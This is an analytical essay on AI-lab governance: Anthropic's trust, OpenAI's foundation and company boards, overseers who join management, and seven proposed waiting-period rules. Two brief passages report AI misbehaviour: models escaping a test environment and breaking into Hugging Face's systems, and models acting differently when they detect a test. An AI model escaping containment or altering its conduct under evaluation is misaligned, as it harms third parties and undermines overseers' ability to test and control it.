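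The answer will also change over time. On November 3, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reported that Anthropic had amended its filing at least once, adding third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. The SEC declared the filing effective on November 18, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each that day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

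Because the company counts as "controlled" under Nasdaq's rules, it may put a manager on the committee that nominates directors, and it has chosen Daniela Amodei. She now supervises Cuéllar, chairs the board and helps pick candidates for it. The trustees are among the few people in the governance structure who do not owe their positions to her or the other founders.

The founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left. The board will then split into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, so that outsiders cannot replace the whole board at once. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. The chief executive will then be an employee without a founder's votes, whose job depends mainly on directors whom the trustees choose. That chief executive would have more reason than today's founders to keep the trustees friendly, and would have few things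 to offer them besides a well-paid job.

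## OpenAI directors who became executives

OpenAI has had managers on its nonprofit board for most of its history, whereas nobody from Anthropic's management sits on Anthropic's Trust. Sam Altman was a director of the OpenAI nonprofit before he became chief executive in 2019, and he sits on its board today. Fidji Simo joined that board in 2024, and a year later Altman announced that she would become one of his senior executives.

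### Sam Altman

In an email written before OpenAI existed, Altman suggested that the person running the lab probably shouldn't sit on its governing board. He proposed that five people, including himself and Elon Musk, decide how to use the lab's technology for the good of the world and find someone else to "run the team". TechYes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* describes the email, which later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

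OpenAI did not keep to this plan. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, OpenAI's earliest tax filings, from 2016, show three directors: Altman, Musk and Chris Clark, an OpenAI employee. The bylaws, which OpenAI filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), put the board in charge of everything the organisation did. The directors were also the organisation's only members, so they elected one another by majority vote and could remove one another with or without cause.

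In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money in return for a capped profit, with the nonprofit's board in control. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, describes the company as a way to pay for increasingly expensive research. Altman became chief executive in 2019 and kept his board seat. The bylaws left the final decision on his appointment to his fellow directors. Public accounts do not show whether he left the room while they discussed it.

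The job apparently came without shares. Altman told Congress that he had no equity in OpenAI, Vox reported. But he has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the energy company Helion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring and monitors whether it keeps its promises. A chief executive with such holdings can gain from the company's contracts even if he owns none of its stock.

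Having managers on the board made it harder for the outside directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside directors did not have a majority, so they could dismiss him only because Sutskever joined them. Three out of six is also just over the 49% limit that California sets for paid directors of its charities, although that limit probably did not apply to OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware.

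Sutskever's vote can also support the case for having managers on the board. Unlike part-time outsiders, he saw Altman's work every day. But he depended on the staff who wanted Altman back, and within days he signed their letter asking for Altman's return. 中国企业家杂志 notes that the letter's first signatory was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had reported problems with Altman's management to the board. Executives can tell overseers a lot about a chief executive, but they may find it hard to stand by a decision to dismiss him.

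Altman returned as chief executive after four days and rejoined the board on March 8, 2024, having been off it for less than four months.

### Fidji Simo

Simo joined the board on the same day. She was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and had previously run the Facebook app. OpenAI (2024) said that she and two other new directors, the physician Sue Desmond-Hellmann and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, had experience leading global organisations.

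On May 7, 2025, fourteen months later, Altman told staff that Simo would become "CEO of Applications" and report directly to him. In the message, which OpenAI (2025) published, he said she had contributed a great deal as a director over the past year. She would leave Instacart over the next few months and start later in 2025. He did not say in the message whether she would keep her board seat, and he did not mention recusal, pay or any part the board played in choosing her.

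Simo's job talks with OpenAI almost certainly took place while she was a director, whereas outsiders cannot tell whether Cuéllar's talks with Anthropic began while he was still a trustee. Fortune (2025) described Simo as a serving member of the nonprofit's board when it reported her appointment. Altman also wrote that a leak had forced him to announce it a few weeks earlier than he had hoped, so the two had probably settled the main points by then.

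The talks also took place while the board was deciding how much control the nonprofit should keep over the business. Altman's message refers to plans for the nonprofit that he had discussed with staff earlier that week. Eight days after announcing Simo's job, OpenAI defended its restructuring plans to California's attorney general against a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. If Simo took part in the board's discussions that spring, she helped decide how closely the nonprofit would oversee the business she was about to help run.

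She may have stayed out of them, and there is no evidence that the job influenced any vote. Under the US federal rules, she would have had to step back from matters affecting OpenAI as soon as she replied to Altman's approach with anything but a rejection. That would have covered nearly all her work as a director of a body whose main task is to control OpenAI. An English charity in the same position would have needed the Charity Commission's authority to hire her, because she received the offer while she was a trustee. American tax law would at most have limited her pay to a reasonable amount.

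| | Sam Altman | Fidji Simo |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the nonprofit's board | By 2016 | March 2024 |
| Executive post | Chief executive, 2019 | Chief executive of applications, announced in May 2025 |
| Who made the appointment | The board had the power under its bylaws | Altman announced it; the board's part is unclear |
| Board seat | Kept until November 2023, regained in March 2024 | Still a director at the announcement; off the board by September 2026 |
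| Recusal | None announced | None announced |
| Pay and equity | He told Congress he had no equity | Not in the announcement |

The two moves differ mainly in who could offer the job. The other directors controlled the post that Altman took, so he had little reason to please management before his appointment. Simo took a job under the chief executive, whom she and her fellow directors could dismiss. An overseer who hopes for a post like hers has a much stronger reason to be lenient.

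There is still a good case for hiring Simo. OpenAI had become a consumer business with hundreds of millions of users, and she had run one of the world's largest apps. After her year on the board, she and Altman also knew how each other worked. Fortune (2026) reported that her role soon grew to cover much of the core business, including introducing advertising in ChatGPT, while Altman concentrated on research and computing power.

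A one-year waiting period from the date of the announcement would also have deprived OpenAI of nearly all of Simo's time as an active executive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* that she had gone on medical leave by early April 2026, and that in July she moved to a part-time advisory role because a chronic illness had worsened.

### The bylaws and the conflict policy

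OpenAI has changed its bylaws since 2017. The old version allowed at most seven directors, and the foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, had ten by September 2026. The old bylaws' article on transactions with interested directors and officers included a section on a conflict of interest policy.

The public has not been able to read OpenAI's current conflict-of-interest policy. From its founding, OpenAI told US tax authorities that anyone could review its governing documents and conflict rules. When WIRED asked for them, OpenAI said its practice had changed and declined to release the rules, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*.

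In March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed Altman's dismissal, OpenAI announced that its board had adopted new governance guidelines and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. The board also set up a whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy. Simo joined the board at that time, so the stronger policy should have applied to her talks with Altman. It may have required her to disclose them immediately and stay out of every relevant meeting. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not disclosed the policy's details, so outsiders can't check whether it covers prospective employment.

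*OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The newsletter relied on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in his case against OpenAI, so the account comes from one side of a lawsuit.

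### The undertakings to the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for two largely overlapping sets of commitments. The commitments to California are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's Department of Justice announced its terms in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

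Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

Several other commitments deal with who sits where. None of them mentions a director who later joins management, but some would affect one.

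| Commitment | Effect on a director who takes a management job |
|---|---|
| A majority of the company's directors must be independent | Stops counting as independent once hired |
| Only independent directors may sit on the company's audit, pay and nominating committees | Must leave those committees once hired |
| The safety committee's chair must not sit on the company's board | No wait before the chair takes a job at the company |
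| At least one other foundation director must stay off the company's board | No wait before that director takes a job at the company |
| OpenAI must have robust conflict of interest policies | Unknown, because the policy is not public |
| Directors on both boards must have yearly training on their duties | None |

The independence commitment comes closest to covering job discussions. Independent directors must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment", and discussing a senior post could easily count as such an interest. But the company's board decides what counts. It can only judge what a director tells it, as with the New York Stock Exchange's broad test.

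The independence commitment also covers only the company's board. The chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, so the commitment does not apply to him. The memorandum bars him from being a director of the company, but read literally, it would allow the company to employ him while he chaired the committee that can stop its releases. The attorneys general would surely object, and his duty of loyalty to the foundation would also be an obstacle. However, the memorandum would not stop him from resigning and becoming the company's head of safety the next day.

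OpenAI's commitments have an advantage over Anthropic's arrangements because a public official can enforce them. California can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, and OpenAI must warn Delaware of significant changes in corporate governance. Anthropic's trust agreement, as its former lawyers described it, leaves enforcement to the company and its stockholders.

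The commitments will also matter if OpenAI lists its shares, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. The foundation alone appoints the directors, so OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company. The exchange would then not require a majority of independent directors, but the memorandum still would.

### The same people on both boards

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted ten directors of the foundation. All except Kolter were also directors of the company. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial firm BNY, had joined both boards in July.

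The attorneys general limited the overlap between the two boards by requiring at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. About seven weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board.

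Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's terms. California's memorandum calls for a "current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, and he was not one when OpenAI signed it, but the phrase probably means anyone on the foundation's board at the deadline. Even Not For Private Gain, which has reason to read the terms strictly, had urged OpenAI to name a second foundation-only director without insisting on an existing one.

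He went from working at the company to overseeing it, which is the direction most independence tests address. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, long enough ago to pass the American exchanges' three-year look-back. He is also still an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation added a one-sentence note to its announcement saying that in this advisory role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. OpenAI could have published a similar note about Simo.

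The overlap creates a conflict because the foundation is supposed to replace company directors who neglect the mission, but nine of the foundation's own eleven directors would be judging themselves. The Danish recommendations on foundations that own companies advise against this arrangement for the same reason. Altman's conflict is greater because he sits on the foundation's board and, unless he recuses himself, can vote on appointing the company directors who can dismiss him.

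The two organisations' interests also differ sometimes. The company must give the foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if they can't agree. A company director might want to keep scarce engineers and computing power for products, while a foundation director should want enough of both for proper oversight. Nine people are now directors of both and have to consider both interests. The foundation must also approve any change to the company's governance guidelines, but if all nine favour a change as company directors, Kolter and Christiano cannot block it at the foundation.

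#### OpenAI's case for the arrangement

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has argued that the restructuring kept the nonprofit in control and gave it "a direct path to major resources", Virginia Business reported. When Vélez and Vince joined, the OpenAI Foundation said their experience running large institutions would help the company serve more businesses and strengthen the foundation's work.

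A supporter could add that shared directors learn of problems sooner, an argument also made for the Novo Nordisk Foundation's overlap. They see the company's papers, question its executives and can act on what they learn without first persuading another body. The company and the foundation also have the same mission, and the directors must consider only that mission on safety matters, so in theory their two roles do not conflict on safety, where the public has most at stake.

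This last argument assumes that directors can set aside the company's finances when they discuss safety, even if they have just dealt with its revenue or share sale. The attorneys general evidently thought this could be difficult, because they required the yearly training for directors who sit on both boards. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers deliver it, so a member of management's staff helps teach the directors who oversee management about their duties to the mission.

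#### The critics' case

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of a coalition that monitors OpenAI, objected to the shared boards as soon as the deal was public. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," she said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

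Not For Private Gain adds that many directors have business ties to OpenAI, and lists six of the ten: Altman, Vélez, Vince, Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi. Vélez's company, Nubank, and Vince's, BNY, are OpenAI customers. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, another large customer, and Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

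All six sit on the company's board of nine. Only three of the nine would be independent if every such tie disqualified a director, but eight would be if only employment did. The board decides which ties count, and Not For Private Gain calls on it to publish its standard and the names of the directors who meet it. Customers want reliable products, so a director who is a customer may still be a strict overseer. But a customer may also want new models quickly, which is a problem when the board has to consider a delay.

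Weissman's charge is weaker than it was in 2025. Testifying in Musk's case in May 2026, Kolter said that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, so the testimony shows that the committee uses its power but not how strict it is. It also offers limited support for having the same people on both boards, because the committee belongs to the foundation and its chair is one of the few directors who do not sit on both. D'Angelo, who sits on the committee and both boards, is the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman, according to Inside Philanthropy.

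The committee's dependence on management for information may be a bigger problem than the overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had noticed signs of trouble as early as May. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. It also found no public sign that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. When asked at the trial about safety research staff at the nonprofit, Taylor said that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Adding foundation-only directors would not fix this unless they also had their own investigators.

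Such directors could still decide a dispute over the chief executive. The company's board has eight non-employee directors, and dismissing Altman takes six of them if the report about the October 2025 bylaws is right. Suppose the eight are evenly split. The four who want him to go cannot dismiss him at the company, but if Kolter and Christiano agreed with them, they would have six of the eleven votes at the foundation. If the foundation still decides by simple majority, they could replace two of his supporters on the company's board and then dismiss him. They would need all six votes, so Altman could keep his job if just one of the six hoped to work for him.

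## Which rules would keep AI lab oversight bodies independent

Public accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules mention no waiting period for an overseer who wants to join management. Reformers have paid little attention to the problem, and their proposals mostly concern what the companies disclose, who monitors them and how much say investors get.

### Published proposals

The most common demand is for documents to be published. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, explain how stockholders could change the Trust's powers and promise to announce any changes. Anthropic met the first demand by filing the agreement in October 2026. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, also has a trust. The Oversight Board (2026) publishes that trust's agreement, including the clauses on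 the trustees' powers to hire help and to amend the rules of the trust's company.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law and charities, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well an AI company is governed because the law requires it to disclose so little. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose its standard for independence. Aprill also worries about the directors who sit on the boards of both the OpenAI foundation and the business, since "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation itself owns 26% of the business.

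In *Berkeley Law professor*, a commentary for Fortune, Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic writes good rules for itself and explains its decisions, but is weak at monitoring and reporting its own failures. He points to corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of them. Gadinis notes that the company is developing an evaluator.

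Investors complain mainly about voting. KSL reported that large American companies have mostly moved to electing every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to stockholders. Anthropic plans staggered terms instead. Annual elections would not address a trustee's prospects of a job in management, because stockholders do not elect trustees.

These proposals would help outsiders see more, but they would not change what an overseer can gain by pleasing management. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that picking five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Rules about later jobs would reduce that risk slightly. The case for a waiting period and the seven draft rules that follow are original analysis, adapted from the laws on officials, auditors and charities. None of these scholars or groups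 proposed them.

### The case for a waiting period

The argument has four premises:

1. The prospect of a job can sway an overseer.
2. A swayed overseer does the most damage on a small body that makes a few large decisions.
3. Disclosure and recusal do not solve the problem.
4. A delay reduces it at a tolerable cost.

Studies of patent examiners and credit analysts support the claim that the prospect of a job can sway an overseer, but the people studied were full-time employees with careers to build. Anthropic's trustees serve part-time on one-year terms, and most may never consider working for the company. If so, a rule meant to remove that temptation would be unnecessary for most of them.

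But the rule would not burden those trustees, since it would delay company jobs only for the few who might take one. Short terms also have the drawback of giving trustees reason to think every year about what to do after the Trust, whereas a judge with life tenure never has to plan a next job. The rule would also extend a principle that the company already accepts. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements designed to insulate trustees from financial interest in Anthropic, and a trustee who expects a salary from the company next month effectively has such an interest.

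One swayed member matters more on a smaller body. Suppose each of the other members independently has an 80% chance of siding with management on a disputed question. One member's vote settles the result only when the others split evenly, which happens 15% of the time on a body of five and 32% of the time on a body of three. Anthropic's Trust had three members for much of 2026, so by this measure each vote counted about twice as much as it would on a full Trust of five. Real trustees talk to each other, which may reduce the effect of one member's leniency or spread it to the others.

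A small body also has few chances to correct a mistake. A patent office that discovers a lenient examiner can recheck hundreds of files, but if a trust elects a director out of leniency, that director may serve for years.

A defender of quick moves from oversight into management could argue from the same facts. If a trustee votes only a few times a year, someone who cares about the mission might do more for it as an executive, who influences decisions every week. Frazier said he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If management usually makes that decision, an executive who takes part in it may matter more than a trustee who helps elect the board.

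This is a strong reason to let overseers join management eventually, but a weaker one to let them join immediately. It also depends on the new executive continuing to think like an overseer. She will have a boss who can dismiss her and probably a large shareholding, so she may become less willing to object just as she gains more influence over decisions.

One could also reasonably object that disclosure and recusal are enough. A well-run body could publish the date an overseer first discussed a job with the company, stop sending her papers, and let the public judge whether she behaved properly. A waiting period may seem no better, since it doesn't reveal anyone's private hopes of a job either.

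Disclosure and recusal take effect only after someone reveals a conflict, and on a body that oversees one company, full recusal means doing no work at all. A waiting period makes a management job at the company less valuable to an overseer from the day she takes her seat, whether or not anyone knows that she wants it. As the earlier example of the $20 million job showed, though, a waiting period would not remove the temptation altogether.

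The waiting period is the hardest part of the rule to defend, because few people understand advanced AI systems well and the companies that build them employ many of those people. The rule would hardly affect most trustees, but it could discourage the safety specialists whom Anthropic's Trust now lacks. The oversight body could pay specialists a modest fee during the waiting period, set when they join so that it cannot depend on how they vote.

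A one-year wait is also long given how quickly AI may advance. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) notes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years. If it takes 18 months, a one-year wait would keep a useful person out of the company for two-thirds of that time, and a two-year wait would outlast it.

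Short timelines also make lenient oversight more dangerous, since the decisions overseers make in those 18 months could be the most important they ever make. But an overseer's inside knowledge also becomes outdated sooner when timelines are short, so a shorter wait is enough to protect it. On balance, this favours a wait of one year over two, with a way to shorten it when the mission requires hiring the person sooner.

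Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to turn away the best candidate for a senior post than directors of an ordinary company, who might worry that doing so would cheat their stockholders. Gadinis reports that in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided in July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery said directors of public benefit corporations must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people. They could reasonably accept a slower hire in return for overseers the public can trust.

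### Seven draft rules

The table gives terms that a lawyer could turn into a contract or a set of bylaws.

| Rule | Draft terms | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of job talks | The overseer and the company each report any approach in writing within three business days, even if the overseer refuses it | The body's chair or its outside lawyer |
| Suspension | Begins with any reply except a refusal; within 30 days the overseer must end the talks or resign | The body's secretary, who controls papers and access |
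| Waiting period | The company may not hire or pay an overseer until 12 months after she leaves the body | The body, and an attorney general where one has an agreement with the company |
| Waiver | The remaining overseers may shorten the wait if that serves the mission, and must publish their reasons before the job starts | The remaining overseers and one outsider, who must agree |
| Review of recent votes | Covers the 12 months before the first approach and any time after it | An outside lawyer who reports to the remaining overseers |
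| Filling the seat | 90 days, after which an alternate chosen in advance takes the seat until the body fills it | The body's secretary, who calls in the alternate |
| Limit on returning | No seat on the body until three years after the company last paid the person | The overseers who choose new members |

All seven rules need a broad definition of "the company". At Anthropic, it should include subsidiaries and the limited liability company that, according to Anthropic, will hold the founders' special voting share. It should also include the Public Benefit Fund, which Kahn says will receive 5% of the company's shares and give money to philanthropic organisations. Otherwise management could offer a trustee a well-paid post at a related organisation that the rules don't cover.

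#### Notice and suspension

Prompt notice shortens the time in which colleagues rely on an overseer without knowing that she has a reason to please management. Unlike the federal rule, this one covers approaches that the overseer refuses, because a polite refusal can leave both sides expecting a later offer. The company must also report the talks, in case the overseer does not.

People could evade this rule by hinting. An executive can praise a trustee's judgement and let her infer that a job might follow. A contract can't prevent that, but it can cover approaches through a recruiter, an investor or a mutual friend.

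Suspension keeps the overseer from voting on her prospective employer and from learning what her colleagues privately think of its managers. The 30-day limit stops her from holding a seat for months while unable to use it. Management could exploit the rule by approaching a troublesome overseer just before an important vote. She can stay in office by refusing, but if she considers the offer, the body loses its critic for that vote. The alternate should therefore step in for suspended overseers too. A former member with no ties to the company would be a sensible choice of alternate.

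An overseer might also end job talks, vote, and then resume the talks. The remaining overseers should be able to extend her suspension after talks end, as federal agencies can, and she should have to resign if she starts a second round within a year.

#### The waiting period and its enforcement

A 12-month waiting period before an overseer can take a management job at the company makes leniency toward the company less rewarding and gives the overseer's inside knowledge time to go out of date. The rule should bind the company, because California law makes an overseer's promise not to take such a job very hard to enforce. The 12 months should start when the overseer loses access to the oversight body's papers, so that no one can resign in name and carry on as an informal adviser.

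The company should also make no promises about work or pay during the waiting period. Suppose it tells a departing trustee that in a year she will receive options to buy shares at today's price. If the shares double by then, she gains as much from the rise as if she had joined at once, so she loses little by waiting. An unspoken understanding would be harder to detect, but also riskier for her, since the executive who hinted at it might leave or forget.

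Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test of a public benefit company comes when the benefit is costly. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The test for this rule will come when management badly wants to hire a particular overseer, and the rule will not last if management can drop it.

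At Anthropic, a contract between the company and the Trust would be more durable, because later directors could not drop it without the trustees' consent. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the company's structure need substantial agreement from several parties, but a contract might not require changing the structure. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, so if all four seats were filled and those directors agreed, they could approve the contract without the founders' support. The Trust could adopt the rules on notice, suspension and review for its own members without anyone else's approval.

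Someone must also be able to sue if the company breaks its promise. As Morley and colleagues described it, the trust agreement leaves enforcement to the company and long-standing stockholders, so people who bought shares in November 2026 may have to wait before they qualify. The contract could instead give a retired judge or another outsider the right to enforce it. At OpenAI, the simplest course would be to add the rule to the memorandum with California's attorney general, who can already take disputes to court.

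The rules need a clear penalty for breaches. The company could lose its right to comment on new overseers for three years and pay the oversight body a sum equal to the hired member's first-year pay, including shares. The body could spend the money on its own investigators. A court might treat such a large payment as effectively a ban on hiring members, so losing the right to comment is the legally safer penalty.

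#### Waivers and the review of votes

A waiver allows a hire to skip the waiting period when the mission urgently needs them. The remaining overseers should grant one only if they can explain why the job can't wait and why nobody else could do it. Their statement should list any conditions and give the dates of the first approach, the notice and the suspension. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and overseers can reasonably accept the same standard for themselves.

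The main danger is that overseers will waive the rules for a colleague because they hope for the same treatment later. Requiring an outsider's agreement helps, provided the overseers choose that person before any case arises. Limiting waivers to one every three years would also stop overseers from coming to expect them. If fewer than three overseers remain in office, they should fill a seat before they consider a waiver, so that the decision could not fall to two friends.

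The review of recent votes is the only one of the seven rules that deals with leniency before the first approach. The outside lawyer would list the decisions on which the overseer cast the deciding vote or led the work, and her colleagues would vote again on those they could still change. The review could not prove much about her motives, and it would miss the questions she never asked. The body could reduce that gap by logging every request each member makes to management. If an overseer sent management twenty questions in one half of the year and two in the next, her colleagues would at least know which period to examine. An overseer who knows about the log could pad it with easy questions, so the lawyer should read the questions as well as count them.

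#### Empty seats and returning executives

A deadline for filling the departing member's seat stops the company from weakening the oversight body by hiring one of its members. German law lets a court fill a supervisory board seat that has been vacant for three months, which suggests that 90 days is workable. With a deadline, the body might rush the choice or accept a candidate management has ready. Having an alternate serve in the meantime reduces that pressure.

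The three-year limit on returning to the oversight body keeps former executives from overseeing their own decisions and from using the body as a place to wait between jobs. It matches the look-back period of the American stock exchanges. The body could get around the limit by calling someone an observer or adviser, so the limit should apply to anyone who receives the body's confidential papers.

### The rules applied to Cuéllar and Simo

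If Cuéllar and Anthropic discussed the job while he was a trustee, both would have had to tell the Trust within three business days. Suspending him before Bernanke joined on July 9 would have left only Shah and Fontaine to choose a new trustee, so an alternate would have been essential. If the talks began after July 9, three trustees would have remained.

Anthropic could not have hired Cuéllar before July 2027 without a waiver. The argument for a waiver would have been moderately good. Dastin reported that the appointment came as Anthropic was dealing with large policy challenges and tension with the Trump administration, and Cuéllar's experience suited the work. But he was the first person to hold the post, so nobody had left it suddenly, and other staff had presumably been handling government relations. He also had a position waiting at Stanford, where he could have spent the year. The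 trustees would have had trouble showing that the job could not wait, though they might have justified a shorter delay.

The review would have covered Cuéllar's whole time on the Trust. Liddell joined the board soon after Cuéllar became a trustee, but Cuéllar had served for almost three months when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's election on April 14. The lawyer would have looked most closely at that election and at any advice the trustees gave about the share sale. There is no sign of anything wrong with either. If the lawyer had found nothing wrong, the finding would have helped Cuéllar, who now has no simple way to show that he acted properly.

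The 90-day deadline for filling his seat would have fallen no later than November 2. The seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus later that month, so an alternate would have held it during the last weeks before the share sale.

At OpenAI, Simo would have had to give notice to someone other than Sam Altman, who was both a fellow director and her prospective boss. Her suspension would have covered the period in spring 2025 when the board was deciding how much control the nonprofit should keep. The board had enough other directors to manage without her. Altman would have had to stay out of any vote on a waiver.

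If the wait had begun on the day of the announcement, it would have delayed Simo by well under a year, since she was not due to start until later in 2025. OpenAI would still have lost nearly all of her time as an active executive.

A waiver for Simo would have been harder to justify than one for Cuéllar, because her post was mainly commercial. OpenAI could have argued that revenue from its products pays for its mission. Overseers should be wary of that argument, since it would justify hiring almost anyone who is good at business. To grant a waiver, they would have needed a more specific reason, such as a shortage of qualified people at a time when the products were causing harm.

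### Four hard cases

If an AI company's chief executive dies suddenly and the board wants an overseer to run the company for a few months, a 12-month wait makes no sense. The remaining overseers should be able to grant a waiver within a day and publish it within a week. The interim post should last six months at most, because the year or more that American and German rules allow is too long for someone who comes from the only body that oversees the company. She should give up her oversight seat, take her pay in cash, and not be a candidate for the permanent job until a year after the interim post ends, so that she doesn't use the post to try out for it.

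The Trust would have elected most of the directors who appoint an interim chief executive at Anthropic, so a trustee could be appointed by people she had helped elect. This is another reason to require the consent of the other trustees and an outsider. A company should also consider its own executives first. Anthropic has seven founders, so it is unlikely to need a trustee for the role.

The rules are harder to set when the company wants an overseer to lead its safety work. This is the strongest argument for letting overseers into management, because such a person might prevent a disaster. But any earlier leniency could also do the most harm in this case. While on the oversight body, she would have judged the safety record of the managers who were about to hire her, and her former colleagues would then depend on her for much of what they know about the company's models.

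Whether a member gets a waiver to take a management job should depend on how much power she would gain and give up. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the risks of a new model, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. A committee member who became OpenAI's head of safety would therefore give up a share in a veto for a mostly advisory job. That would probably hurt the mission, so the committee should refuse a waiver. An Anthropic trustee has no announced veto over releases, so taking the equivalent job at Anthropic could increase her influence.

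Even at Anthropic, the trustees should grant a waiver only if the member's new post gives her some protection from management. For example, the company could agree to let her report to the trustees without permission and to hear from them before dismissing her. It might be better for the oversight body to employ the expert itself. She could work inside the company and test its models, while the overseers paid her and decided whether to keep her. Management would then have no job to offer as a reward, and the overseers would gain their own investigator. The body would need outside approval to hire one of its own members, as an English charity does, and she would have to give up her seat.

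A consultancy can pay as well as a job and is easier to arrange quietly. Like the American rule for audit committees, the rules should therefore cover any payment or benefit from the company except the overseer's ordinary fee and expenses. They should not exempt small sums, because a small contract can lead to a larger one. Some overseers would lose a speaking fee as a result, but most could afford that.

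Whether to allow unpaid work is less clear. Bernanke's contribution to Anthropic's economic research could help the company understand how AI affects workers, and forbidding it would waste his knowledge. The Trust could allow such work if the other trustees approve it each year and it appears on a public list. Payments to an overseer's outside employer need more care. Several of Anthropic's trustees have led charities or research institutes, which are likely candidates for grants from a fund with 5% of the company's shares. A large grant could influence a trustee as much as a consultancy would. Larry Ellison's possible gifts to Stanford raised a similar concern for the judge in the Oracle case. The fund should not give money to an organisation run by a trustee or by anyone who left the Trust within the past year.

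The last case is an overseer who moves to a rival lab. She could reveal confidential plans, and she may have a reason to be too strict, since delaying the overseen company's next model would help her future employer. Notice and suspension should apply from her first reply to the rival, and the body should cut off her access the same day. Her duty to keep the company's secrets should continue after she leaves.

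A promise by the overseen company can't stop a rival from hiring an overseer, and an overseer's promise not to join a rival would face the same trouble in California as any other such promise. The labs could agree not to hire each other's overseers, but such agreements between employers can break antitrust law. Paul Christiano's career suggests that banning these moves would also be a mistake. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation more than two years after he left Anthropic's Trust. By then, most of what he had known about Anthropic's plans was probably out of date. The move also put an experienced safety researcher on the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, and few people could take his place.
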